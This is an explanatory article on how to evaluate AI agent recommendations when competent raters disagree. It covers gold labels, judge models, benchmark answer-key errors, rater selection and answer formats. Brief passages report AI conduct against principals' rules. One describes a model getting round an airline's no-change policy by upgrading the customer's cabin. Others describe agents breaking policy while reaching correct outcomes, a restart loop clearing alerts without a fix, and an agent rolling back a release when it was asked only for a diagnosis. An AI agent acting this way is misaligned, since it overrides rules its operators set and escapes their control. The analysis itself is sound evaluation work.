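# Evaluating agent recommendations when no single correct answer exists

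## When an agent's recommendation has several defensible answers

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and can use tools, for example to read logs, query a database, send a message or run a command. Agents propose or take actions that staff would otherwise decide on, such as rolling back a software release, refunding a customer or escalating a patient to a doctor. Anyone who plans to rely on an agent needs to know how often its actions are right, and the usual way to find out is to compare them with what competent people would have done. But competent people often disagree. Engineers argue about whether to roll back a release, and clinicians who follow the same patients remotely differ on which ones to escalate.

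A *recommendation* is an action that an agent proposes or takes. An *item* is a situation together with the agent's recommendation for it, and a *rater* is a person who judges items, also called a reviewer, annotator or assessor. A *judge model* is a language model used as a rater. The *reference* is whatever the evaluator scores the agent against. It is usually a *gold label*, a single answer per item that the evaluator treats as correct. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) distinguish the gold label, which is often an expert's answer, from the ground truth it stands in for. They add that the ground truth may be unknown or contested, and that there may not be a single one.

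### Scoring against one stored answer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service test that clearly illustrates the standard method, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) still describes it as widely adopted. In one retail task, a language model plays Mei Davis, a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, her instructions (which the agent cannot see) are to choose the one that saves more money and ask how much each would have saved. The agent passes if returning the bottle is the only change it makes to the order database and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Otherwise it scores zero.

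Yao and colleagues wrote the tasks so that only one outcome is possible. They drafted a customer's instructions, ran an agent on them, looked for places where the customer might have answered differently (an unstated payment method, for instance), and added detail until only one final database was possible. The resulting tasks can be scored quickly and repeatably without raters, but they exclude situations in which two competent people would choose differently.

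Even with that care, stored answers are sometimes wrong. On Princeton University's HAL agent leaderboard, *τ-bench (airline, original)* carries a warning that 24 of its 50 tasks have known grading or specification problems. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves those tasks out and lists their faults, which include answer keys that cancel flights the airline's policy forbids cancelling.

Tests of agents that respond to outages use stored answers too. *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (2025) scores a recommendation partly by word overlap, which is the number of words it shares with the stored answer divided by the number of words in the stored answer. If the stored answer is a rollback command, an agent that recommends waiting will score close to zero on this part, however good its reasons.

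Other benchmarks check the result instead of comparing the agent's action with a stored one. According to *Incident-Arena* (2026), AIOpsLab passes any repair that leaves every service up. This allows several actions to count, but it can also let a bad one pass. *SREGym* (2026) reports that a generic loop that keeps restarting the software clears the alert in 8 of 18 repair problems from another benchmark, ITBench, without fixing the defect. An agent that rightly waits gets no credit, because the service is still down when the check runs.

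### An outage with three possible responses

Suppose a web service starts to fail shortly after a new release. The agent may recommend rolling back to the previous version (R), restarting the service (S) or waiting for more data before changing anything (W). There is a case for each. Rolling back removes the most likely cause, but also the release's intended improvements. A restart is quick and easy, but may only hide the fault. Waiting preserves the evidence but leaves customers without the service. Ten competent engineers review the situation and each say which options they would accept as reasonable and which one they would choose.

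| Number of raters | Options they accept | Option they choose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | R and W | R |
| 2 | R only | R |
| 3 | W only | W |
| 2 | S and W | S |

The middle column gives each rater's *response set*, all the options the rater considers reasonable. The right-hand column gives each rater's answer to a *forced choice*, in which the rater must pick exactly one option. An evaluator who collects only forced choices cannot distinguish the three raters in the top row, who would have been content to wait, from the two below them, who think waiting is a mistake.

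### Four situations behind a split

The table does not show why the engineers differ. There are at least four possible reasons, and the evaluator should handle each one differently.

There may be one right answer that some raters have missed. For example, a line in the logs may plainly show that the release is at fault, and the engineers who would rather wait may have overlooked it. Many specialists can miss the same answer. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,690 multiple-choice questions about what a technician should do when a monitoring rule fires on a machine such as a chiller or boiler. Each question has one correct option, which comes from rules that engineers had refined over several years. Nine practitioners who tried a sample of 40 questions averaged 45.0%, and none of the nine chose the stored answer on 12 of them. That result alone could equally mean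 that the answer key is wrong, but leading language models picked the stored answer on 10 of the 12, which suggests that it can be worked out from the question. However, the leading model still chose the original answer 63% of the time after De Silva and colleagues inverted the condition, so some of that success may come from matching familiar patterns.

Raters can also miss the same problem. *ARGUS* (2026) tests an agent that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run services across a group of machines. Two raters gave 30 scores each. In four cases where both gave full marks, an adjudicator with operational experience lowered the score because the advice read as correct but an experienced responder would not have acted on it. Agreement among the ten engineers would therefore not have shown that a recommendation was right.

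Several answers may also be equally good. For example, rolling back at once and waiting ten minutes may both end well. In the *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), annotators who compared agents' plans with a reference plan used a separate label, "Correct but Different", for plans that worked by another route, and the evaluation includes 54 such plans. Automatic scoring tends to get such cases wrong. The first version of the evaluator in *From Evidence to Action* (2026) rejected four valid runs, one because the agent had obtained the same fact from a different tool.

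In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) call correctness "set-valued" when the governing rules support more than one decision. They examined 6,760 cases in which a model and a human moderator on Reddit disagreed about a post. A score based on agreement alone would have marked the model wrong in every case, but a judge model that checked its decisions against the written rules rated 80.6% of them defensible. That share includes posts where the moderator had applied an unwritten norm, so it doesn't measure how many posts had two good answers. It also depends on a language model's reading of the rules.

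Sometimes the answer depends on a fact that the raters do not have. For example, whether to roll back a release may depend on whether it changed the database format. If it did, the previous version may be unable to read the new records, and rolling back would make matters worse. Otherwise, rolling back is fairly safe. Raters who are not told will make their own assumptions and then appear to disagree about the action. Harvey and colleagues use the term "impossibility" for cases where the data do not contain enough information to determine the answer. They distinguish it from ambiguity, which comes from flaws in the instructions to raters. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of labelling a message that contains a slur reclaimed by the group it targets. Nobody can judge whether the message is hate speech without knowing who wrote it. Raters in such cases need the missing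 fact, and adding more raters does not help. If the agent could not have known the fact either, waiting for more data may have been the best recommendation it could make.

Finally, the answer may depend on whose priorities count. An online shop on its busiest day wants the service back within minutes, while a bank may care more about keeping a record of what happened to each payment. Two engineers who agree on every fact can therefore recommend different actions. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found a similar split among experts who rated AI responses about mental health, even after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scale. On boundaries, one expert rated 92% of the responses 2, while another spread ratings across 3, 4 and 5. Their comments attributed the gap to a view about what an AI must disclaim and showed no sign of confusion about the rubric.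 This was a single panel, and the paper presents the result only as proof that such a split can occur. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that merging such positions into one recommendation can hide whose priorities prevailed.

Researchers who study text labelling have drawn up similar lists. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reports one by Sandri and colleagues that includes sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. It omits cases where two answers are both right and the same rater would accept either. This omission matters little for a label such as "offensive" but a lot for actions, as the top row of the outage table shows. *Legitimate disagreement* is the difference between raters that remains after the evaluator has removed mistakes, carelessness and missing information. It includes differences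 that arise from equally good answers and from differing priorities.

### Opposing conclusions from the same data

The most direct evidence that agents can give different answers without any of them being wrong comes from data analysis, where an agent's recommendation is a conclusion and a reviewer can inspect the method behind it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents four questions on which human researchers have disagreed, such as whether immigration lowers public support for the welfare state. For each question, they wrote two opposing personas, each a short paragraph of prior beliefs, and ran 20 agents with each persona. The data, the underlying model and the instruction to analyse rigorously were the same for all agents. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report, for a total of 160 reports.

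Agents with a pro-immigration persona tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, while those with the opposite persona tended to report that it lowers support. The average gap between the two groups was 72% of the gap that an earlier study had found between human research teams with opposing views who analyzed the same data. The groups' results were nearly identical in the first round. They drifted apart as the agents chose what to try next, and the choice of a final model widened the gap again. Much of the difference depended on modeling decisions that seem harmless. For example, models that measured immigration by the number of immigrants already in a country mostly gave negative effects, while those that used new arrivals tended to give positive ones.

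A judge model checked the 160 reports for major methodological errors and passed 137. Miao and colleagues then gave 40 of the analyses to human reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics. Three reviewers assessed each analysis, without being told the persona or that an agent had done the work. At least two of the three passed 31 of the 40, including analyses from both sides of each question. The reviewers did not agree closely on which analyses were defensible. Their average pairwise agreement was 0.30 on AC1, a chance-corrected measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

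This is good evidence that careful reviewers will accept several incompatible answers to one question, but weaker evidence that all of those answers are sound. The reviewers looked only for major errors, and they saw a summary of the reported model without the 99 models the agent had set aside. Miao and colleagues also ran the immigration question on data they had shuffled to break any real link between immigration and welfare attitudes. The correct answer was then that immigration had no effect, but the two groups still reported opposing effects, though with a smaller gap (0.008, compared with 0.020 on the original data). A defensible method can therefore lead to a false conclusion, and raters who see only the end product may be unable to tell.

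### Correct, but not what the user wanted

*User intent* is what the person who gave the agent its task wanted, including what they left unsaid. An action can suit the facts and break no rule, yet still not be what that person wanted. Suppose the engineer on call asked the agent to find out why the service was failing, and the agent rolled back the release. The rollback may have been technically right. But as Mirsky and colleagues point out, people often authorise an agent to gather information while expecting to make the consequential decisions themselves. This engineer may also have had reasons for leaving the release in place that weren't recorded in any log.

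Grading against a stored answer can fail an agent that did what the user asked and pass one that did not. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had 496 results from four benchmarks reviewed by experts, who judged 92 of the official verdicts wrong. In one task from τ²-Bench, the follow-up to τ-bench, a customer who was cancelling two flight reservations asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent added up the two remaining bookings, $402 and $306, and answered $708. It failed because the stored figure was $1,628, which included the flights the customer had asked to cancel. In another task, the customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without returning anything. It passed because the stored answer called for no change to the database, and the agent had made none.

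Those two verdicts are mistakes that a better answer key would fix. A case from Anthropic's testing of its model Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to fix. The airline's policy forbade changes to basic economy tickets, but it allowed passengers to move to a higher cabin, where tickets could be changed. The model upgraded the customer and then changed the flight. The rubric called for a refusal, so the model's score went down. In a January 2026 guide to evaluating agents, Anthropic wrote that the model had "failed" the test as written but had found a better solution for the user. It was better for the customer, but the airline presumably had a reason for selling tickets that nobody could change. According to company documentation quoted in the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, the behaviour disappeared once the policy stated that it was meant to prevent any path to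 a modification.

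## Deciding what raters judge: correctness, rules and user intent

Claude Opus 4.5 got the airline customer a new flight by a method that the test's rubric did not allow. To judge whether that was a good recommendation, a rater must first decide how much the customer's benefit counts against the airline's rule. Raters who weigh the two differently will give opposite answers, and their ratings will not show why they disagreed. Narrower questions show the reason for the disagreement. They also let the evaluator answer some questions from records and use raters only for the rest.

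### Six questions in place of one

The question "Was this a good recommendation?" combines at least six separate questions. The table applies them to an agent that has just rolled back a release during the outage described earlier.

| Question | In the outage | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraints: did the action stay within fixed limits? | Did the agent have permission to change this service? | A program that reads the permissions and the action log |
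| Factual premises: were the facts behind the action true? | Did the errors start after the release? | Logs and other records |
| Task correctness: did the action deal with the problem? | Did the rollback remove the fault? | Outcome checks in part, otherwise raters |
| Policy compliance: did the action follow the written rules? | Was this an emergency, in which the rules allow a rollback without approval? | A program if the rule is precise, otherwise raters |
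| Warrant: was it right to act at all? | Was there enough evidence to change anything yet? | Raters who see only what the agent could have known |
| User intent: did the action fit what the user wanted? | Did the engineer on call want a rollback or only a diagnosis? | The engineer |

A hard constraint, such as a spending cap, has no exceptions and needs no interpretation. Policy compliance is a separate question because someone usually has to decide whether a rule covers the case.

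Judgments of correctness, rule compliance and user intent often differ for a single action. A rollback can remove the fault but break an approval rule and go beyond what the engineer asked for, which was a diagnosis. If raters give one overall score, some will raise it for the repair and others will lower it for the breach.

It helps to settle the constraints and premises before any rater sees the item. If the agent lacked permission, raters have no judgment to make. If the logs show when the errors began, the evaluator can give every rater that fact.

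### What records can settle

Shopping is a convenient case because a catalogue holds most of the relevant facts. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) contains 662 tasks in which an agent must recommend one product. Each task has a list of requirements, such as a colour, a minimum average rating or a maximum price after a voucher. The researchers fixed the expected values in code before a language model wrote the customer's words, so the judge model compares the product with a set target. A task can have several right answers, because the agent passes if it picks the intended product or any other that meets every requirement. Of 1,838 passes, 83 were for a different product. When an agent fails, the grading identifies the requirement it missed.

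Other records show only that an action was well formed. *RecToolBench* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that answer vague requests for products and places by calling software tools. On tasks that needed a single call, the small model Gemma-3-4B named a tool that existed 99% of the time but picked the expected tool only 49% of the time. Checking only whether the tool existed would have made the model look almost perfect. The 49% may be too low, because each choice was compared with a single stored answer and another tool might sometimes have worked. For their hardest tasks, Chen and colleagues supplied no reference sequence of calls, because several sequences may be valid.

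### Why a bad outcome does not prove a bad recommendation

A sound recommendation can turn out badly because it is a choice made under uncertainty. Outcomes are therefore an imperfect test of a recommendation, even though they seem to need no raters, since the service either recovered or did not.

Suppose that in outages like this one, a rollback restores the service nine times in ten and a restart four times in ten, with equal costs and side effects. The rollback is the better recommendation. But an evaluator who grades 100 rollbacks and 100 restarts by their outcomes will mark about 10 of the rollbacks wrong and about 40 of the restarts right. The records also show only what happened after the action the agent took. A service that recovered after a rollback might have recovered without it.

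Outcomes are more informative across many cases than in a single one. If rollbacks are expected to restore the service nine times in ten but do so only six times in ten over several hundred outages, either the estimate is wrong or the agent is choosing the wrong moments to roll back. For a single item, raters should see the information the agent had when it acted and make their judgment before learning the outcome.

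An agent can also break a rule and still reach the correct outcome. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of τ²-Bench's airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, who found that 8 to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the airline's policy even though the final database was correct. For example, an agent might skip a required check on a customer who happens to be eligible, but skipping it for the next customer could let through someone who isn't.

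### One set of episodes, judged on three axes

Im's own study shows what the split looks like in practice. Two agent models handled 90 τ²-Bench tasks, 50 for an airline and 40 for a shop, 24 times each, which gave 2,160 conversations, or episodes. Two people then labelled 120 of the episodes independently, with a yes or no on each of three axes:

- Task correctness: the agent handled a legitimate request correctly, or properly refused or redirected an illegitimate one.
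- Policy compliance: the agent did not violate the written policy.
- The decision to change data: the agent made a change when one was needed and held back when it was not.

The two labellers saw the policy, the customer's situation, the full conversation and every attempted change, but not the benchmark's stored answers or any automatic verdict. One was Im, who had designed the study, and the other was a colleague at the same company, so they may have agreed more than strangers would.

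| Axis | Same answer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Task correctness | 84.2% | 0.686 |
| Policy compliance, first round | 65.0% | 0.317 |
| Policy compliance, second round | 74.2% | 0.306 |
| Decision to change data | 75.0% | 0.477 |

Cohen's kappa is another chance-corrected measure, on which 0 is the level of agreement expected by chance. Policy compliance was the hardest axis, although both raters were reading the same document. After the first round, they met to align their criteria and agreed to judge compliance by the state of things at the end of the conversation, so an agent that broke a rule and then repaired the damage would count as compliant. They then relabelled all 120 episodes. The share of matching answers rose, but kappa did not, because both raters now answered "compliant" more often, which increased the number of matches expected by chance. The new criterion is also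 closer to an outcome check than to a judgment of how the agent behaved, because it considers only whether the agent left things in a permitted state.

The two labellers disagreed on at least one axis in 62 of the 120 episodes. They settled those cases at a meeting and wrote down their reasons. Some of the disagreement came from a gap in the rubric. In seven episodes, the customer confirmed a change but ended the conversation before the agent made it. At the meeting, the labellers added a rule that the agent should still have made the change.

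Im compared the final labels with four automatic evaluators. The first was the benchmark's own scoring against stored answers. The second and third used a judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, which read the conversation and the tool calls in separate runs, one without the policy and one with it. The fourth and simplest was a rule based on whether the task called for a change to the data and whether the agent made one. The table gives the share of episodes on which each evaluator matched the human label, weighted to represent all 2,160.

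| Evaluator | Task correctness | Policy compliance | Decision to change data | All three axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| Judge model | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% | 49.6% |
| Judge model with the policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% | 52.1% |
| Two-fact rule | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% | 66.4% |
| Always answering "yes" | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% | – |

When the judge model judged the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of the 2,160 episodes, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed. Based on the human labels, most of those passes were probably mistakes. On task correctness, the judge model wrongly passed an estimated 39.9% of all episodes and wrongly failed 1.8%.

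The judge model was weakest where an agent should have refused. In one episode, the agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request although the policy did not allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge model passed the episode. The labellers found 11 such forbidden changes. The judge model passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy, while the benchmark's scoring and the two-fact rule caught every one. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of them when it was not given the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the labellers had judged right on every axis.

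The two-fact rule caught 24 of the 53 episodes in which the labellers faulted the decision to change data. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent was right to make a change but made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. To use the rule, someone also has to specify in advance whether each kind of request should lead to a change. That is much less work than writing out a full correct answer, and a company could do it for its own refund or rollback requests.

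No evaluator did better on policy compliance than a rule that always answers "compliant". The two human labelers agreed so little on that axis that it is hard to tell whether the evaluators or the labels were at fault, and Im declines to rank the evaluators there. On the other two axes, the main results held when Im used only the labels that both people had agreed on from the start. All the agents, simulated customers and judge models came from one company, so the exact percentages may not apply to other systems.

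### Asking the user

None of Im's axes covers everything a user might have wanted. The customers were simulated, and their instructions stated what they wanted. In ordinary use, the user is the best source of that information.

A user's answer shows whether they accept a recommendation, but it is poor evidence of whether the recommendation is correct or follows the rules. A customer may be delighted with a refund that the rules forbid, and an engineer may accept a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Users can judge whether a recommendation is sound only if the agent gives them the means to check its work, and evaluators rarely test whether it does. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of ten well-known benchmarks and a test of judge models. None of the 11 scored whether a model's output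 helps the user verify it.

General satisfaction ratings also reflect things other than whether the agent did what the user wanted. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) analyses about 5,000 user-rated conversations with an assistant for manual tasks. Ratings tended to be slightly lower when the greeting took more turns, which has little to do with whether the user got the help they wanted. A narrower question works better, such as "Did you want the agent to make this change, or to ask you first?" Asking it again once the user can see what the agent did also helps, because a message that reports success may be wrong.

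Many users never answer, but their next message can serve as a substitute. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), annotators labelled developers' satisfaction with an AI coding assistant from what the developers wrote after each response. The protocol targets perceived satisfaction because correctness is extremely hard to judge without knowing the user's intent and the task. Annotators chose "Cannot Judge" if they could not decide within about three minutes. A complaint in the next message is useful evidence, but silence or a change of subject is ambiguous. Counts of user behaviour are even weaker evidence. In the study of manual tasks, none of the 39 features, which included the user's intents and the stage of the task, correlated strongly with the ratings.

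### Asking other people what the user wanted

Most evaluations use outside raters, who read a transcript and imagine themselves in the user's place. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently people do this. In the study, 124 crowd workers rated 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. They answered 18 questions about each conversation as if they were the person looking for a film, and each conversation received about five sets of ratings.

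Müller and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in ratings came from differences between conversations, rather than from differences between raters or noise. For a single rating, the share was 0.30 for satisfaction and for the accuracy of the recommendations, and 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. Averaging about five ratings raised these shares to 0.69 and 0.41. One outsider's judgment of what a user thought is therefore unreliable, but an average of several is usable for some questions.

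Raters' average score can be stable and still differ from the user's own judgment. Müller and colleagues compared the raters only with one another and had no ratings from the people who had asked for the films. In the study of manual tasks, which had users' ratings, three annotators rated transcripts "from the user's perspective" and gave an average of 2.7 out of 5, lower than the users' own average. The paper attributes the gap to the annotators' stricter standards, so hiring more annotators with the same standards would not close it.

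In the film study, ratings of satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the system again also rose and fell together so closely that they amounted to a single judgment. Ratings of accuracy, understanding and ease of use formed another such group. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the answers to specific questions. Splitting a judgment into six questions therefore does not guarantee six separate judgments, which is another reason to remove the checkable questions from the form.

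### Writing the preferences in advance

An evaluator can avoid guessing what a user wants by inventing a user with set requirements, hiding some of them from the agent, and checking whether the agent finds them and acts on them. In EComAgentBench, some requirements are in the customer's request, some are in a profile that the agent must look up, and some are revealed only if the agent asks the right question. GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the requirements in the request, 69.8% of those in the profile and 70.9% of those it had to ask about. Almost every model read the profile, so the usual failure was to ignore what it contained.

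This measures how well an agent recovers and uses preferences that somebody has already put into words. It leaves out preferences that the designer did not think of and those that a real customer forms only after seeing the options. Scripts also miss some well-aimed questions. Du and colleagues examined 651 and found that 24 did not trigger the scripted answer because they lacked the expected keywords.

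A language model can play the user more freely. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) took 74 web tasks with automatic checks and had simulated users with different backgrounds request them in their own words. One user, hiring someone on a freelancing site, asked for confirmation of a fixed price before the agent sent anything. The agent stopped before sending the offer, so it failed the automatic check, but the simulated user gave it 5 out of 5. Such requested stops made up 11.2% of the cases in which an agent lost points. Conversely, when agents met every requirement of the original task, the simulated users with backgrounds gave the top rating only 62.7% of the time.

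Those satisfaction ratings came from the same language model that played the users, and a model can imitate how a user talks without applying the user's standards. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared coding sessions with real and simulated users and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of judgments, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is evidence only that the simulated users converse realistically. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a user who asked for a YouTube channel package that included a logo and a banner. In replays with a simulated version of that user, an agent that delivered files and an agent that supplied only prompts received similarly positive feedback. A real customer who needed a logo would presumably have noticed that the second agent hadn't delivered one. *Lost in Simulation* reports that tests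 with simulated users underestimate an agent's success with real people on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones.

Whichever source the evaluator uses, the judgment about intent applies to the whole system the user dealt with. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of two clinical tools built on the same model. When a clinician asks about a drug interaction, one answers directly, while the other first asks for the patient's history, medications and allergies. One tool might serve a user well and the other badly, so testing the model alone could not show whether either tool does what clinicians want.

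### Different users, or different readings of one user

Ratings of user intent can split because raters disagree about what one user wanted or because different users wanted different things. Suppose the same outage happens to ten engineers at ten companies. Six want the agent to restore the service at once, four want only a diagnosis, and everyone who knows them agrees on what each one wanted. If the evaluator pools the ten answers as one item, the six-to-four split looks like disagreement between raters, even though each engineer's case is a separate item with a clear answer.

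Suppose an engineer writes, "The service has been failing since the release, please sort it out," and ten raters split six to four over whether that authorised a rollback. They disagree about what one person meant, so the evaluator can ask the engineer, who may say that either reading was fine.

When users want different things, the evaluator should score each recommendation against what that user wanted, and a good agent will act differently for different people. When raters disagree about what a single user wanted, the request was probably unclear, and the agent may have done best to ask. Agents do not always ask useful questions, however. In PersonaCUABench, only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out.

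To tell differing wishes from differing interpretations, the evaluator needs to record which user each item belongs to and have several raters judge each user's case. If raters agree on each case but their answers vary from user to user, this suggests that the users want different things. Disagreement within a case suggests that raters are interpreting it differently. Pooling results across users can hide large differences between them. In PersonaCUABench, a single model's average completion score differed by 0.10 to 0.13 between its best and worst user groups, nearly as much as the nine models' scores differed within a group. Some of that gap reflects how clearly each group stated its request, so it doesn't measure differences in wishes alone.

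### How the question changes the agreement

Even with the same raters and the same material, agreement depends on what the evaluator asks. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to seek information that a task requires but the request does not mention. To check their training data, they showed two people 100 pairs of questions that an agent might ask next. The raters judged whether each question addressed a need that the task had not stated, and which question in each pair was the better one to ask.

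The two people agreed 87.8% of the time on whether the first candidate in a pair reached an unstated need (0.756 after correcting for chance), and the figures for the other candidate were almost identical. They agreed less often on which candidate was better, matching on 67.9% of the 56 pairs for which both gave a preference (only 0.241 after correcting for chance). Two judge models showed a similar gap (0.878 against 0.556) when both questions asked them to choose between candidates, so the difference does not come only from comparing a yes-or-no question with a choice.

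The candidates were search queries from a question-answering benchmark rather than from real users, and only two people rated them. Still, the result suggests that raters may well agree on whether an agent noticed that the engineer would need to know about the database format, but are less likely to agree on whether checking the format was a better next step than restarting the service. An evaluator with only two raters can put more trust in their answers to the first, narrower question.

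Ratings of business advice vary in the same way. In *Beyond Sentiment*, Bhandari, Jain and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns one-star customer reviews into recommendations for the business. Two experts rated 90 sets of recommendations from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The agreement figures below use a form of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement.

| Quality | Agreement |
|---|---|
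| Feasibility | 0.533 |
| Specificity | 0.376 |
| Expected impact | 0.358 |
| Novelty | 0.250 |
| Actionability | 0.104 |
| Bias | 0.000 |
| Non-redundancy | -0.004 |
| Reading clarity | -0.044 |

Feasibility meant that a small or medium-sized business could afford the advice and carry it out. Actionability meant that the advice set out concrete steps. Although the two criteria sound similar, the experts agreed moderately well on feasibility and hardly at all on actionability, a fivefold difference. An evaluator who had used only one of them would have reached a conclusion about expert agreement that depended on which one they chose.

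Most outputs scored 4 or 5 on many of the qualities. When scores cluster like this, kappa can be close to zero even if the raters usually give the same score, so the low figures do not all mean that the experts disagreed. Bhandari and colleagues averaged the eight qualities into one composite, which gives feasibility and reading clarity the same weight, even though the experts' ratings separated better advice from worse on feasibility and barely varied on reading clarity.

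## Collecting the ratings: answer format, choice of raters and their number

Ten engineers with fixed opinions about the outage can, as a group, put rolling back first under one answer format and waiting first under another. The choice of raters and what they see beforehand can also change the result, so the evaluator should settle all three before collecting any ratings.

### Whom the raters represent

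A panel's ratings estimate what a larger group would say, so the evaluator should name that group first. Examples in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) include all of a system's users in one region and specialists such as licensed radiologists. For the outage, the natural group is engineers who take turns on call and would have to deal with the consequences of the decision. Product managers might care more about keeping the new release's features. An evaluator who wants both views should recruit enough of each group to report them separately.

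Raters also need to understand the material, which a short test can check if its questions have undisputed answers. *Beyond Labels* (2026) describes a crowdsourced study that excluded anyone who missed even one check question. The researchers could be that strict because they had designed the questions to have one clear answer for anyone who understood the task and paid attention. For the outage, a fair question would be when the errors started, according to the log. Asking whether to roll back would exclude engineers for holding a minority view.

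Relevant experience is harder to use as a criterion, because its effect depends on whether raters draw on it. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 104 people, some with relevant lived experience, rated how harmful a set of scenarios was. The researchers prompted 60 of them to draw on their own experience and used the other 44 as a control group. In the control group, the average harm rating was 2.88 among people with lived experience and 2.68 among the rest. With the prompt, the averages were 3.16 and 3.08. The prompt raised the ratings more than lived experience did. An instruction such as "think of an outage you have handled" can affect the ratings, so every rater should get the same one.

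Raters' backgrounds do not always affect their ratings. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people per situation chose between two actions, one of which showed a particular trait. People in all the recorded demographic groups were similarly inclined to choose that action. To find out whether a characteristic such as years on call affects the ratings, an evaluator has to record it for each rater.

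### Rating alone and without knowing the source

Each rater should answer before hearing what anyone else thinks. If a senior engineer speaks first and four colleagues follow, five votes for a rollback may represent one opinion. Discussion should come afterwards, and it is useful when, for example, one engineer has noticed a log line that the others missed. The evaluator should keep both the first answers and the revised ones. Im's two labellers worked in this order, which made it possible to see how their meeting affected agreement.

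*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of the phrase "rather than" in research papers, shows how to collect independent ratings. Two language researchers marked whether each of 1,000 uses of the phrase annoyed them. They worked in different random orders, without seeing each other's labels or the documents the sentences came from. In a later set, one of them unknowingly labelled ten sentences twice and gave the same label each time. Hidden repeats help to separate disagreement between people from one person's inconsistency, but ten is a small number. Someone who changed their mind a quarter of the time would still match on all ten about 6% of the time.

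Raters should not see the verdicts of models either. In *GEB-Bench* (2026), people identified the abstract pattern behind pictures, stories and mathematical statements with models' answers on screen. When the intended label was hidden, raters chose it as the only suitable one 86.1% of the time. Some may have been following the models, so this figure could overstate how often they would have chosen the label on their own. Agreement was only 60.0% in the 8% of submissions made after raters had revealed the intended label. They may have revealed it mostly when an item was hard, since it seems unlikely that seeing the label made them reject it.

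An agent's recommendation can influence raters in the same way. To avoid this, the evaluator can show raters the situation alone and ask which actions would be reasonable before revealing the recommendation.

If the study compares several agents, or an agent with human engineers, raters should not know which of them made each recommendation. Removing the name may not be enough, because length and layout can reveal the source or sway raters directly. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that is based on users' side-by-side comparisons of two models and adjusts for response length, text formatting and loading time. For recommendations, it is simpler to use one template that puts the action first and the reasons after it, and to keep the lengths similar.

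### Reasons and confidence

It is hard to tell from a rating alone why the rater gave it. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), five people judged whether a text or picture supported a statement, contradicted it or did neither. Each person chose a label, wrote a short reason for it and marked their certainty from 1 to 6. They had a spoken briefing beforehand, and newcomers could practise on a copy of the interface. If a rater in the outage example writes "the release changed the database format, so going back is unsafe", the evaluator can check that assumption against the records.

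A confidence rating cannot replace a response set. One engineer may be certain that rolling back and waiting are both fine, while another accepts only a rollback but doubts their own reading of the logs. If each must choose one action and rate their confidence, both may choose a rollback and mark 3 out of 6. The evaluator can distinguish these cases by asking first which actions are reasonable, and then how likely the rater would be to change that answer after another hour with the logs.

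### Four answer formats

The table shows how the ten engineers would answer in each of four formats. As before, R stands for rolling back, S for restarting and W for waiting.

| Format | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which one action would you take? | R 5, W 3, S 2 |
| Response set | Which actions would be reasonable? | W 8, R 5, S 2 |
| Pairwise comparison | Which is better, R or W? | R 5, W 5 |
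| Graded scale | How good is each action, from 1 to 5? | Depends on how each engineer uses the scale |

Under forced choice, where each engineer must pick one action, rolling back gets the most votes. When the engineers can name every action they consider reasonable, waiting comes first, because five engineers who would choose something else would also accept it. Rolling back and waiting tie in a direct comparison, because the two engineers who would restart the service accept waiting but not a rollback, and so vote for waiting.

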